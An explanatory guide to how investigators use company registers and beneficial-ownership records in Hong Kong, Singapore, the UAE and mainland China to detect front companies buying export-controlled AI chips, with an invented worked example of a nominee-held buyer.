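# Using Company Registers and Ownership Records to Investigate Suspected AI Chip Procurement Fronts

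## Why chip investigators read company records

A company register is an official list of the companies formed under one jurisdiction's law. Each entry holds some mixture of name, number, date of formation, address, directors and shareholders, and in many places anyone can buy a copy. Journalists, researchers, government agents and the compliance staff of chip sellers read these entries when they suspect diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user or use that export rules do not authorise. Often they have only an order for expensive AI servers from a firm nobody in the trade has heard of. The sums can be very large. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and one company, Megaspeed. An unknown buyer may be honest, and checking its register entry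 is a cheap first step in finding out.

### Which chips, and why the parent company matters

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, classifies chips by a score called "total processing performance". The score is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800. Under the thresholds in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip is in the strictest category if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores 1,600 or more and its score per unit of chip area is high enough.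 Sales of such chips to China need a licence, and until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then allowed case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 (a score below 21,000, with a limit on memory bandwidth too). The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half of what US customers receive. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for stronger chips.

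A Chinese company that cannot get the chips it wants this way has a reason to buy through a company in another country. The law firm Miller & Chevalier described the rules after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing a short-lived plan for worldwide licensing, as permitting sales to many destinations while keeping strict controls on China and some other countries. Moving the purchase abroad is not enough to escape those controls. Since November 2023, a licence has been necessary for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements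 for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies wherever the buyer itself is located. The January 2026 rule is harsher on the foreign subsidiary, which faces a presumption of refusal for the same H200 that its parent might obtain at home. So for a good while a Singapore firm could order freely if its parent was in Singapore but not if its parent was in Shenzhen, which gave a firm with a Shenzhen parent a reason to hide who owned it. The list of easy destinations keeps changing. BIS (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment in July, while BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added licence requirements in November for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

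### An invented buyer and the people behind it

Suppose Alder, a trading firm in Singapore, orders 200 AI servers. (The names in this example are invented.) Alder has one shareholder, Birch, a British Virgin Islands company that exists only to own shares. The shares in Birch are in the name of Mr Crane, who is also Alder's only director. In a private agreement, Crane has promised to hold those shares for Dune, a cloud company headquartered in mainland China, and to follow Dune's instructions. Dune provides the money for the servers and will run them. Ms East founded Dune and owns most of it.

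| | On paper | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Buyer, and end user on the export forms | Front company |
| Birch | Registered shareholder of Alder and its apparent ultimate parent | Empty vehicle that Crane holds for Dune |
| Mr Crane | Director of Alder, registered shareholder of Birch | Nominee |
| Dune | Absent from the files of Alder and Birch | End user and real ultimate parent |
| Ms East | Absent from the files of Alder and Birch | Beneficial owner |

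A front company buys goods in its own name for a buyer it conceals. The end user is the organisation that finally uses the chips. A registered shareholder is the person or company recorded as holding the shares, and a nominee is a director or shareholder who holds the position on behalf of someone else. Crane is both a registered shareholder and a nominee, so the record of his shares in Birch is accurate, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about whose money is at risk. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, whether or not the records name them.

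Control is the power to decide what a company does. It usually comes with a majority of the shares, but it can also come from a seat on the board, authority over the bank account, or a loan the lender can call in at will. Dune has control over Alder because it decides what Alder buys, even though Crane signs the contracts. Financial regulators include control in their definition of ownership. The rulebook entry *Beneficial owner*, for instance, covers anyone with "ultimate effective control" and the person on whose behalf a transaction takes place, and it allows a company to have several beneficial owners at once.

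US chip rules are narrower in one respect, because they depend on where a parent company is headquartered, not on which person owns it. If Ms East had bought Birch with her own savings and Dune held no stake in it, Alder would have an owner with obvious ties to a Chinese company but no Chinese parent. The headquarters test would then seem not to cover Alder, though a sale that was really for Dune would still need a licence. An investigator who finds the person at the end of the ownership chain may therefore still have to look for a parent company.

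The term "front company" has a stricter meaning in work on money laundering. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) is a joint study by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. It uses "front company" only for a fully functioning business that disguises illicit financial activity, and "shell company" for one with no independent operations, significant assets, continuing business or employees. Birch is a shell in that sense. Alder could be either. It is called a front here because of what it does for Dune, whether or not it also has staff and ordinary customers. If it does, its file will look much like any other trading firm's.

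Nominees are lawful in most countries, as the same study notes, so finding one proves little. But nominees, particularly informal ones such as relatives and business associates, appeared in a large majority of the study's 106 concealment cases. The hidden owners seldom relied on indirect control alone. Most combined layers of companies and helpers with some direct chain of ownership, which gives investigators something to find in registers. The study may overstate how often such a chain exists, because it covers only cases that authorities had managed to describe and so excludes owners who left no trace.

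### Ownership, control and the whereabouts of the chips

Investigators need to establish who owns Alder, who controls it and where the servers went. These are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three because, in the simplest case, a Chinese company owns the buyer, directs it and receives the goods. Alder could belong to Dune and keep every server in a Singapore data centre. The sale would still have needed a licence because Dune is headquartered in China, even though no chips went there. Alder could also belong entirely to a local family that resells the servers to Dune at a markup. The ownership records would then be accurate and complete, but they would not reveal Dune's involvement.

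BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network, as cloud providers do, was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US controls before November 2026 therefore did not bar a foreign data centre from serving customers in restricted countries. Dune could have rented time on an unrelated company's servers in Singapore without involving Alder. So evidence that a Chinese company was using chips abroad in, say, 2025 is not evidence of a breach, unless something else was wrong with the sale or the supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

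Company records bear most directly on ownership. A searcher can use Alder's file to trace its ownership to Birch and, if Birch's file is available, to Crane. The trail may end there, showing who holds the shares but not who benefits. Even a partial chain can matter in law. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending some restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence, which is usually refused. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026.

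The files are less complete on who controls a company. They name directors, and some registers also record charges, which show that a company has pledged assets to secure an obligation and can reveal a lender with strong influence over it. The files don't include Crane's private agreement with Dune or the messages in which Dune tells him what to order.

Company records contain almost nothing about the servers. Annual accounts might show a large stock of equipment, but they appear months late and don't give its location. The registered address is only where the company receives official mail. Export paperwork uses a separate set of roles defined in the BIS regulations: a purchaser who makes the deal, an intermediate consignee who handles delivery, an ultimate consignee who receives the goods, and an end user. Alder's forms can name Alder as purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user. Under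 the BIS rules, exporters are supposed to ask who will receive an item and what they will do with it, but a company registrar has no reason to ask either question. Investigators have to get the answers from shipping documents, serial numbers, or someone who inspects the racks in person.

### The usual order of work

Different kinds of investigators tend to work in a similar sequence. The closest official guide is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which is written for exporters, but many of its checks are also useful to investigators.

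The work starts with a name from a shipment record, a public tender or a tip. The investigator first has to settle which company the name belongs to. This is record matching, which means deciding whether two entries refer to the same person, company or place, and it is easy to get wrong. Two companies may have similar names, such as Alder Trading and Alder Technology, or one Chinese name may have several English spellings. The investigator also has to establish the company's role in the deal. A shipment record may name a freight forwarder that only handled the shipping, and an investigator who mistakes it for the buyer can spend days researching the wrong company.

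The investigator next reads Alder's register entry, its accounts if the law makes them public, and any registered charges, then does the same for Birch and each owner above it until the chain reaches a person or a company whose records are not public. BIS advises exporters to check a customer's ownership structure for a parent in China or another embargoed country, and treats a customer's refusal to identify its parent as a warning sign.

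The investigator uses the filings to list people, addresses and dates, noting the source of each. Dates deserve more care than they usually get. A director who resigned in 2023 is little help in investigating an order placed in 2025. BIS suggests checking whether a customer was founded after October 2022, when the controls began. This is useful, but demand for AI chips took off at about the same time, and many legitimate buyers are just as new.

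Investigators then search for each item on the list separately. They check whether Crane sits on other boards and who else uses Alder's address or telephone number. Aggregators, commercial databases that copy, join and resell records from official registers, let them run these searches across many countries at once. The BIS warning signs include an address the same as or similar to that of a party on a US restriction list, a supposed end user at a law firm or virtual office, and a telephone number from the wrong country. An overlap may be innocent. Company service providers, which are firms that form companies for clients, supply the same address to many unrelated clients.

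Last, the investigator checks the findings against evidence from outside the registers. BIS recommends comparing a customer's line of business with what it ordered, confirming that the data centre has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment, and visiting the site or sending an independent auditor. Two hundred servers with eight top-end chips each would draw about two megawatts, so if Alder names a serviced office as the installation site, the investigator can reject its account without using the ownership records. A careful investigator also puts the findings to the company and looks for an innocent explanation.

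Throughout an investigation, it helps to label each claim by how it was reached. "Birch holds all of Alder's shares" is a statement from a filing. "Crane is acting for Dune" is an inference, perhaps a good one if Crane turns out to be a manager at Dune's subsidiary. "Alder broke US export law" is a conclusion for a court or an agency, and company filings alone can't establish it.

### Where the evidence comes from

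Official filings are the starting point, and they are good evidence of what a company told the registrar on a given date. Commercial databases have wider coverage but introduce copying errors, stale entries and mistaken matches between people with the same name. Neither source can show how easily someone like Ms East could stay out of the files. Researchers test that with field experiments, in which they pose as customers, write to company service providers and count how many will set up a company without asking who is behind it.

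Journalists' reconstructions of particular buyers combine filings with interviews, leaked documents and site visits. They show the method at its most thorough, though readers often cannot check the confidential parts. Court records have an advantage because prosecutors can compel the disclosure of bank statements and messages, which would expose Crane's agreement with Dune. However, an indictment is only an accusation until there is a plea or verdict, and court cases cover only schemes that someone detected.

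## What the Hong Kong and Singapore registers show

The Hong Kong and Singapore registers hold much the same facts about a company, but a change of owner can appear much later in Hong Kong's. A transfer of shares in a private Singapore company has no effect until the registrar updates the official list of shareholders. In Hong Kong, a buyer's name can lawfully stay out of the public file for more than a year. Someone checking a firm that has just placed its first large order for servers may therefore find the current owner if the firm is registered in Singapore, but the previous owner if it is registered in Hong Kong. Both places also require companies to record who really controls them, but the public cannot see those records.

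### What a Hong Kong company files

Hong Kong had 1,609,720 local companies at the end of June 2026, after 122,481 new registrations in six months (Companies Registry, 2026). To form one, the founders file an incorporation form, the articles (the company's internal rules) and a business registration notice, according to the service firm 3E Accounting. Incorporation is cheap, with an online fee of HK$1,545 (about US$200) before the separate business registration fee, according to the Companies Registry's *Price Guide to Main Services* (2025). Directors and shareholders may live anywhere. A private company needs at least one human director and a company secretary, who handles its official paperwork and must live in Hong Kong or, if it is a firm, have an office there. Many small companies hire a company service provider as secretary, so the only local name in a file may belong to a firm with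 hundreds of other clients.

The registrar then issues a certificate of incorporation. Under the *Companies Ordinance*, Hong Kong's company law, the certificate is conclusive evidence that the founders met the registration requirements, but it doesn't show that what they wrote was true. Section 62 relieves the registrar of any responsibility for verifying the information in a document, or even the authority of the person who delivered it. The registrar can reject a form that is incomplete or conflicts with earlier filings, which catches careless errors but not false information that is consistent across filings. The deterrent is criminal punishment, since a false statement in a filing can bring a fine of HK$300,000 and two years in prison.

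A Hong Kong company has 15 days to report a new or departing director or secretary, or a new registered address, and a month to report an issue of new shares. The Companies Registry's *Filing Requirements of a Local Limited Company after Incorporation* (2017) gives these deadlines and the one for the annual return, a yearly statement of the company's officers, share capital and shareholders. A private company must deliver the return within 42 days of each anniversary of its formation. The fee is HK$105 if the return is on time and HK$870 to HK$3,480 if it is late. A late company also risks prosecution, but the late fee alone would do little to deter a firm spending millions of dollars on servers.

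Transfers of existing shares are reported more slowly. The Companies Registry requires no form when a shareholder sells. Instead, the company reports the sale in its next annual return, which must list every transfer since the previous return, with the seller, the buyer and the date of each sale. A company that files on its anniversary and is sold the next day can legally wait more than thirteen months to report the sale. Because the return gives the date of each sale, an investigator looking back at an old order can often work out who held the shares at the time.

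Private companies in Hong Kong do not have to file accounts with the annual return, so a searcher usually cannot learn from the register whether a company that ordered US$50 million of equipment had any revenue. Registered charges are a partial substitute. When a company pledges certain kinds of asset to a lender, it has one month to file a statement of the charge and a certified copy of the agreement behind it. If it misses the deadline, the charge becomes void against a liquidator and other creditors, according to the Companies Registry, and only a court can extend the time. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to make sure the charge is filed. There is no deadline for reporting that a debt has been paid off, so an old charge may secure nothing. A finance firm that owns the servers and leases them to the buyer may not appear in the list of charges.

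### Searching the Hong Kong register

The Companies Registry's *How to Obtain Company Information* (2025) lists free access to a company's date of incorporation, present and past names, registered charges and an index of every document it has filed. The index gives filing dates, so a searcher can spot unusual activity before paying for any documents. For example, three forms filed in one week after four quiet years suggest that something happened at the company.

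| Search | Price (HK$) | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | 22 | Registered address, share capital, shareholders, current directors, secretary |
| Companies where a person is a director | 22 | Current directorships only |
| Annual return or incorporation form | 18 | Shareholders and officers as the company reported them |
| Copy of a charge agreement | 23 | Lender, assets pledged, terms |
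| Most other forms, such as a change of director | 10 | The change and its date |

The document prices apply to downloads without an account. An annual subscription of HK$500 lowers them slightly and adds keyword search. Without a subscription, a searcher has to know how the company's name begins, so a search for "Alder" will find Alder Trading but not New Alder Trading.

The shareholder list in the company report may be out of date, even though the report looks current. According to Companies Registry guidance, the list comes from the incorporation form or from annual returns and share issues, so it also misses recent share sales. The date of the last annual return, which is free to view in the document index, shows how old the list could be. To get around the delay, an investigator can pay a fee to inspect the company's own register of members, which Hong Kong law opens to the public, but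 the request also alerts the company that someone is looking.

On 27 December 2023, Hong Kong's Companies Registry replaced the old company number with each company's business registration number as its identifier (*What's New*, 2026). An investigator may therefore find different numbers for the same company in a 2022 contract and a 2026 filing.

### Two directors with one name

Hong Kong used to release directors' home addresses and full identity-card or passport numbers. Researchers relied on the numbers to tell namesakes apart. The government restricted both in three phases:

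- From 23 August 2021, companies could mask the details on the registers they keep themselves.
- From 24 October 2022, the Registry stopped releasing the details from newly filed documents.
- From 27 December 2023, people named in documents of any age could apply to have the details withheld, under the Companies Registry's *Commencement of Phase 3 of New Inspection Regime* (2023).

The register now shows a correspondence address, which can be the company's office, instead of the director's home address. Full identity numbers may still be visible in documents from before October 2022 if nobody has applied to hide them. Certain people, including liquidators, public officers, lawyers, practising accountants and financial institutions, can request the withheld details when their work requires it, but journalists and independent researchers have no such right.

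Only a partial number remains public. For a Hong Kong identity card, it is the opening letter or letters and the first three digits, such as A123. Three more digits are hidden, so up to a thousand card numbers can share each visible string. If two directors have the same full name and partial number, the Companies Registry adds one of the hidden digits to the results of a search by director to show that they are different people. The Registry calls such cases rare, but they may not be rare among people with common names. During the debate over the restrictions, *HKSAR Companies Registry*, a page on Webb-site, the database founded by the investor David Webb, reported eight pairs of matching masked numbers from a quick search on a single popular name.

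The extra digit helps only in that search. Somebody comparing two annual returns sees "A123" on each and has to decide whether the same person signed both. A match on full name and partial number is good evidence if the name is uncommon and weaker if it is common. A director who renews a passport may receive a new number and look like two people. A shared correspondence address, a matching signature or an older document with the full number can help show whether two records refer to the same person.

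### Hong Kong's closed record of controllers

Since March 2018 most Hong Kong companies have had to keep a significant controllers register, a list of the people who ultimately own or control them. It must list anyone who holds, directly or indirectly, more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. To identify these people, the company must examine its own agreements and send notices to anyone it believes is a controller or knows one. The Companies Registry treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee holds them for, so an accurate register would name the beneficial owner.

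The company keeps this register at its registered office or elsewhere in Hong Kong and does not send it to the Registry. Officers of nine bodies can demand to see it, including the police, customs, the tax authority and the anti-corruption commission. The Companies Registry's *Keeping of the Significant Controllers* requires them to be carrying out a function under Hong Kong law. A person named in the register as a controller may also see it. Neither US export-control agents nor chip sellers have a direct right to inspect it, but a seller can ask the customer for a copy. Foreign companies that only register a branch in Hong Kong do not have to keep one.

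### Singapore's business profile

The Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA) runs Singapore's register and sells extracts through the Bizfile website. A free search shows whether a company is live and has a valid registered address. The main product is the business profile, which costs S$5.50 (about US$4) according to *Step 1*, ACRA's guide to its information products. The profile contains the company's name, number, status, registration date, address, main line of business and paid-up capital, according to the field list on Scam.sg, an unofficial consumer site. It also identifies the directors, secretaries and shareholders and lists registered charges. Separate extracts from the registers of members and officers start at S$11, and ACRA gives home addresses only to categories of people specified by law. The People Profile, also sold separately, shows a person's positions in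 other companies.

Singapore's shareholder data are more current than Hong Kong's because of a 2016 change to its Companies Act. ACRA now keeps the official register of members for private companies, and a buyer becomes the legal owner of shares only when ACRA updates that register on the company's instructions. The registered shareholder may still be an offshore company.

| Event | Deadline in Hong Kong | Deadline in Singapore |
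|---|---|---|
| Director joins or leaves | 15 days | 14 days |
| Registered address changes | 15 days | 14 days |
| Existing shares change hands | Next annual return | No effect until ACRA's register changes |
| Private company's annual return | 42 days after each anniversary | 7 months after the financial year ends |
| Company grants a charge | One month | 30 days, or 37 if made abroad |

Singapore companies generally file financial statements with the annual return, and ACRA's *Data policy statement* lists these among the documents open to the public. A S$50 report adds financial ratios and the auditor's opinion to the basic profile. The main exception is the solvent "exempt private company", which has no more than 20 shareholders and in which no other company holds a beneficial interest, directly or indirectly. Dormant companies can also be exempt. A trading firm owned by an offshore holding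 company therefore has to publish accounts, while a firm whose shares are registered to one person may not have to. If that person secretly holds the shares for a company, the firm doesn't qualify for the exemption, but ACRA would have to learn of the arrangement to know that.

Charges work much as they do in Hong Kong. An unregistered charge is void against a liquidator and creditors, so lenders make sure that the company files. ACRA still sells profiles of struck-off companies, but these omit the address, according to ACRA's *Buying a Business Profile via Bizfile*. It is worth buying a suspected front's profile before the company is struck off, because the address may be the best lead to related firms. Some commercial resellers offer more history, such as the changes of address and past directors listed in BizInsights' *products and pricing*.

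### Nominees and controllers in Singapore

Every Singapore company needs at least one director who ordinarily lives there, so foreign owners often hire a local one. Until recently, the public could not tell such a director from one who ran the business, because companies kept private lists of their nominees and gave them to officials on request. That changed on 16 June 2025, when an amending Act of 2024, cited in ACRA's *Registers of Nominee Directors Guidance for Companies* (2025), took effect. Companies must now send the details to central registers of nominee directors and nominee shareholders. Existing companies had until 31 December 2025 to do this, and new ones file when they register. Companies must report later changes within two business days of updating their own lists.

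Under ACRA's *Central Registers of Nominee Directors and Nominee Shareholders*, business profiles now identify nominee directors and shareholders. The central registers also record the nominator, the person for whom the nominee acts, but ACRA's *Filing with the Central ROND & RONS* describes this information as not fully available to the public and meant to help law enforcement. A searcher can therefore learn that a director acts for someone else without learning who. A profile with no nominee label is hard to interpret, because a company without nominees looks the same as one that has failed to declare them.

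Singapore's counterpart to the Hong Kong controllers register is the register of registrable controllers. It also uses a 25% test for shares and votes and covers people who exercise significant influence by other means. Each company keeps a copy at its registered office or its filing agent's office. Unlike Hong Kong, Singapore also collects the information centrally. Companies have had to lodge it with ACRA since 2020, and the regulations that Legal Wires summarises include a part on the central register. Only public agencies can search the central register, and they can use it to enforce the law without first approaching the company, so they can make enquiries without alerting it.

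Singapore tightened control of the firms that supply nominees at about the same time. The Corporate Service Providers Act 2024, in force since 9 June 2025, requires businesses that form companies or supply officers or addresses in or from Singapore to register with ACRA and check who their clients are. Nobody may act as a nominee director by way of business unless a registered provider has arranged the appointment and judged the person fit for it. The providers' client files could be far more informative than a business profile, but only officials can obtain them.

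### One trading firm in both registers

This section gives Alder, the invented buyer of 200 AI servers, a history. Mr Finch formed it on 1 March 2021 as Alder Kitchen Supplies and owned all the shares. On 20 April 2026, after filing that year's annual return, he sold them to Birch, the British Virgin Islands company. Mr Crane replaced him as sole director the same day, and the company changed its name to Alder Compute. It ordered the servers in June and pledged assets to a lender, Elm Finance, on 1 July. As before, Crane secretly holds Birch for Dune, Ms East's cloud company in mainland China.

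Suppose an investigator searches for Alder on 1 September 2026. The table shows what she would find if Alder were a Hong Kong company and if it were a Singapore one, assuming it had met every filing deadline.

| Field | Hong Kong | Singapore | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | 1 March 2021 | 1 March 2021 | Registrar |
| Former name | Alder Kitchen Supplies | Alder Kitchen Supplies | Registrar, at the company's request |
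| Director | Crane, since 20 April 2026 | Crane, since 20 April 2026 | Company, with Crane's consent |
| Shareholder | Finch | Birch | Company |
| Registered address | A service provider's office | A service provider's office | Company |
| Line of business | Not in the company report | Computer wholesaling | Company |
| Charge | Elm Finance, 1 July 2026 | Elm Finance, 1 July 2026 | Company, with the lender's agreement |
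| Nominee status | No such field | Crane labelled a nominee, if declared | Company |
| Controllers | Closed | Closed | Company |

The formation date is the most reliable field in the table because the registrar set it, and in Singapore the year forms the first four digits of the company's number. It is also the most misleading, because it gives no information about the firm that now uses the name. An investigator who relied on BIS's check for buyers founded after October 2022 would pass Alder as an older business. Since May 2025 Hong Kong has also let foreign companies move their legal home there without forming a new company, so a file may contain both a re-domiciliation date and an earlier date of incorporation abroad.

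Several fields point to April 2026 as the key date. In Hong Kong the investigator would see a new director and a new name, with Finch still listed as the owner. She could reasonably infer that he had sold his shares, but she would not yet have a document showing the sale. Alder need not report the transfer until its next annual return, due by 12 April 2027, some ten months after the order. If Birch had taken control by subscribing for a large block of new shares instead of buying Finch's, Alder would have had to report it within a month. The Singapore profile, by contrast, would name Birch at once.

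Neither file would show a change of ownership above the direct shareholder. If Finch had transferred his Alder shares to Birch years earlier and then sold Birch to Crane, Alder's shareholder would still have been Birch after the sale, so an investigator relying on the shareholder field would have missed it. The only possible signs of the sale would have been the new director and the new name.

Accounts would not settle the matter in time. In Hong Kong, there would probably be none to read. In Singapore, the solvent kitchen business did not have to publish accounts while Finch owned it personally, but Birch's purchase ended that exemption. If Alder's financial year ends in December, the first accounts covering the servers are due by the end of July 2027. They could be very informative, because a company with little capital would have to show in its balance sheet where the money for 200 servers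 came from.

Most of the remaining entries are Alder's own claims. It chose the description "computer wholesaling" and gave an address where a service provider collects its post. ACRA sensibly advises caution about a business that cannot be reached at its registered address, but a service provider's receptionist can satisfy that check. The charge is better evidence because Elm Finance could lose its security on the loan if the filing is wrong. The agreement may also identify a guarantor. If Dune guaranteed the loan, its name could be found in the Hong Kong file for HK$23, although Crane had kept it out of every other document.

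Officials with access to the closed registers would learn more if Alder had told the truth, but the Hong Kong and Singapore registers might still differ. Hong Kong's definition covers people who control a company and companies that hold its shares directly. An accurate Hong Kong register would therefore list Birch, which holds the shares, and Ms East, who controls Alder through her stake in Dune. It would not have to list Dune, which holds no shares in Alder directly. An officer applying the US headquarters test would still have to connect Ms East to Dune.

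## Registers in the UAE and mainland China, and the databases built on them

In most of the United Arab Emirates, the search that reveals Birch's name in Singapore would return a trade licence but no shareholders. In mainland China, it would return shareholders, capital and a telephone number for free, but only if the searcher knew the company's Chinese name. Many investigators therefore start with aggregator databases, but these add errors that a searcher who doesn't know the underlying registers will struggle to spot.

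### Why the UAE has no single full register

Each of the UAE's seven emirates licenses companies on its "mainland", the territory outside the free zones, which have their own business rules and usually their own registrar. The law firm Al Tamimi & Company, in *Showing Its True Colours* (2020), counted two financial free zones, 29 commercial free zones and 39 registries in all. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Legal Persons and Arrangements in the UAE* gives the same total and describes a gradual effort to align the registries' procedures. FATF's assessment, *United Arab Emirates' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, linked the number of registries to "a real risk" that people would misuse companies.

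The UAE's nearest thing to a national register is the National Economic Register, described on the UAE Government's *National Economic Register* page as a platform shared by federal and local authorities. Zawya's *Ministry of Economy launches National Economic Registry* reports that the ministry later relaunched it as "Growth", a database of business licences from all seven emirates. Anyone can search it without an account, by licence number or by name in Arabic or English, according to Know Your Customer, a firm that sells company checks. Results show the licence number, address, permitted activities and a manager's name. The manager may be an employee or a nominee, and the central bank's description of the public entry does not mention owners. If the national search fails, the UAE Government's *Verify business licences* page lists separate searches for individual emirates.

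The two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own company laws and more open registers. The DIFC register includes a company's name, number, activity, telephone number and address, according to org-id.guide's *Dubai International Financial Centre (AE-DIFC)*. It can also name shareholders and directors, but some companies may move those names to a closed "Private Register". Al Tamimi & Company's *Securing Confidentiality* says this option is usually associated with family offices but may also cover companies that individuals use to hold shares in another DIFC company. A shareholder's name may therefore be missing from a DIFC file for a lawful reason. ADGM's register records every change of director and shareholder, according to Arnifi, a company service provider, so it is the most useful of the UAE registers for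 dating a change of ownership.

Ordinary free zones publish far less. According to Legalmondo's *How to Find Company Information in United Arab Emirates*, someone who knows a company's exact name can often view its licence on the zone's website, but nothing else. Mainland companies' legal documents are not public either.

| Source | What a member of the public can usually find |
|---|---|
| National Economic Register | Licence number, address, activities, one manager |
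| DIFC | Company details and telephone number; shareholders and directors unless they are on the Private Register |
| ADGM | Legal status, directors, shareholders and changes to them |
| Ordinary free zone | The licence, if the searcher has the exact name |

The registrars themselves have much more information. UAE law requires commercial registers to hold owners' names, contact details and identity numbers, and details of directors and beneficial owners, according to the law firm LY Lawyers.

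### Who may see a UAE company's owners

The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Decision No. (109) of 2023 on Regulating the Beneficial Owner Procedures* (2023) contains the main rules, which cover the mainland and the commercial free zones. A company must identify every individual who ultimately owns 25% or more of its capital or votes, including through a chain of companies, or who controls it by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the directors. If it cannot find one, it must name a senior manager instead. Within 60 days of getting its licence, the company must send the registrar its lists of beneficial owners and shareholders, and it must report later changes within 15 days. A nominee director has 15 days to tell the company that he is one, and the shareholder list must identify the person he represents.

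The registrar must publish a company's name, legal form, address and senior managers, but neither the registrar nor the ministry may disclose the lists of beneficial owners or shareholders without written consent from the beneficial owner or nominee. Hong Kong and Singapore close only the list of beneficial owners to the public. If Alder were in an ordinary UAE free zone, Birch's name would be as confidential as Ms East's.

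Government bodies in the UAE can obtain both lists on request. The ministry may also exchange shareholder data with foreign authorities and use its powers to obtain beneficial-owner data for them, which gives US export-control agents, but not journalists or chip sellers, a possible way to get the data. The lists' accuracy depends on what companies report. Under the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Decision No. (132) of 2023* (2023), the first penalty for failing to record a beneficial owner properly is a written warning with 15 days to correct the record. A company set up for one large purchase might close before it faces a second penalty.

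DIFC and ADGM are exempt from the federal decision. DIFC has had its own regime, also with a 25% test, since the *Ultimate Beneficial Owners Regulations 2018*.

An older electronics case shows why the closed lists matter. In June 2006 BIS restricted exports to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, and to related companies and people, after concluding that they had acquired electronic components that could be used in improvised bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The order was an administrative measure, not a conviction, and it depended on treating several firms as one network. Today the National Economic Register would list the licence, address and manager of each firm in such a network separately. The entries would not connect two firms unless they shared an address or a manager.

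### What the Chinese register publishes

Mainland China publishes its main company data on one website, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023) requires the registration authority to publish each company's name, address, capital, line of business and legal representative there. The authority must also publish the shareholders' names for a limited liability company, which may have up to 50 shareholders. For a joint stock company, it need only publish the founding shareholders' names, so someone who buys in later may not appear.

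The State Council of China's *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Disclosure (Revised in 2024)* (2024) give the authority 20 working days to post registration data, share pledges, mortgages over movable property and penalties. (Equipment-financing records can reveal more about how a buyer paid for its servers.) The original version, *企业信息公示暂行条例* (2014), gives companies 20 working days to post a transfer of shares. A change of shareholder should therefore appear within about a month, whereas a Hong Kong company could lawfully take more than a year to disclose one. A buyer of shares also has a reason to make sure the transfer is registered, because the Company Law does not let anyone rely on an unregistered change against an outsider who acted in good faith.

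In mainland China, as in Hong Kong, an applicant is responsible for the truth of what it files, under the current company registration rules, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *公司登记管理实施办法* (2024). The authorities pick companies at random for inspection, so they probably don't look closely at most annual reports in any one year.

Some Chinese records may be missing. Information that touches on state secrets or national security needs official approval before publication, which could affect the records of a buyer with military customers. China also limits foreigners' access to company data, so a failed search from abroad does not show that a company doesn't exist.

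#### The unified social credit code

Every Chinese company has an 18-character identifier called the unified social credit code. It appears on the business licence and also serves as the company's tax number, according to the OECD's *China TIN*. The first two characters identify the type of authority and organisation, the next six the place of registration, and the next nine the organisation itself. The last is a check character.

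To test a code, a program gives each of the first 17 characters a value from 0 to 30 and multiplies it by a fixed weight for its position. The weights are the remainders when successive powers of 3 are divided by 31. The code passes if adding the check character's value makes the total a multiple of 31. For the specimen code 91350100M000100Y43, the weighted sum is 1,640, and the final 3 raises it to 1,643, which is 53 × 31. The test catches any single wrong character and any swap of two neighbouring ones, so it is useful for codes copied from a blurred photograph of an invoice. An invented code with a correct check character will still pass, so LookupTax's *China TIN number guide* advises checking the code against the Publicity System as well.

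The code stays with a company when its name changes, and companies with similar names have different codes. An investigator who can get the code from a contract, tender or licence has solved most of the problem of matching records to that company.

#### The legal representative

A Chinese company must have one legal representative, a director or manager who acts in its name. A contract signed by this person binds the company even if its internal rules forbade the signature, as long as the other party acted in good faith. If the legal representative resigns, the company has 30 days to appoint another.

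The legal representative has more power than an ordinary director in Hong Kong but need not own any shares. The representative can be an employee, or a nominee who signs whatever the real owner sends.

#### Promised and paid-in capital

A limited liability company's registered capital is the amount its shareholders have promised to contribute (subscribed capital), while its paid-in capital is the amount they have actually contributed. Since July 2024, China's Company Law has given shareholders five years from a company's formation to pay in full. The draft transition rules that Xiamen Torch High-tech Zone reproduces gave companies formed earlier until 30 June 2027 to shorten longer payment schedules.

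Suppose a one-year-old company has a registered capital of RMB 100 million (about US$14 million) and a paid-in capital of zero. Its shareholders have not yet contributed any capital, so the registered figure doesn't show that the company could afford servers. If it did buy servers, it may have borrowed the money or received it from a customer. The gap is a reason to ask who paid, but it is lawful and common among new firms, so an investigator can infer little else from it.

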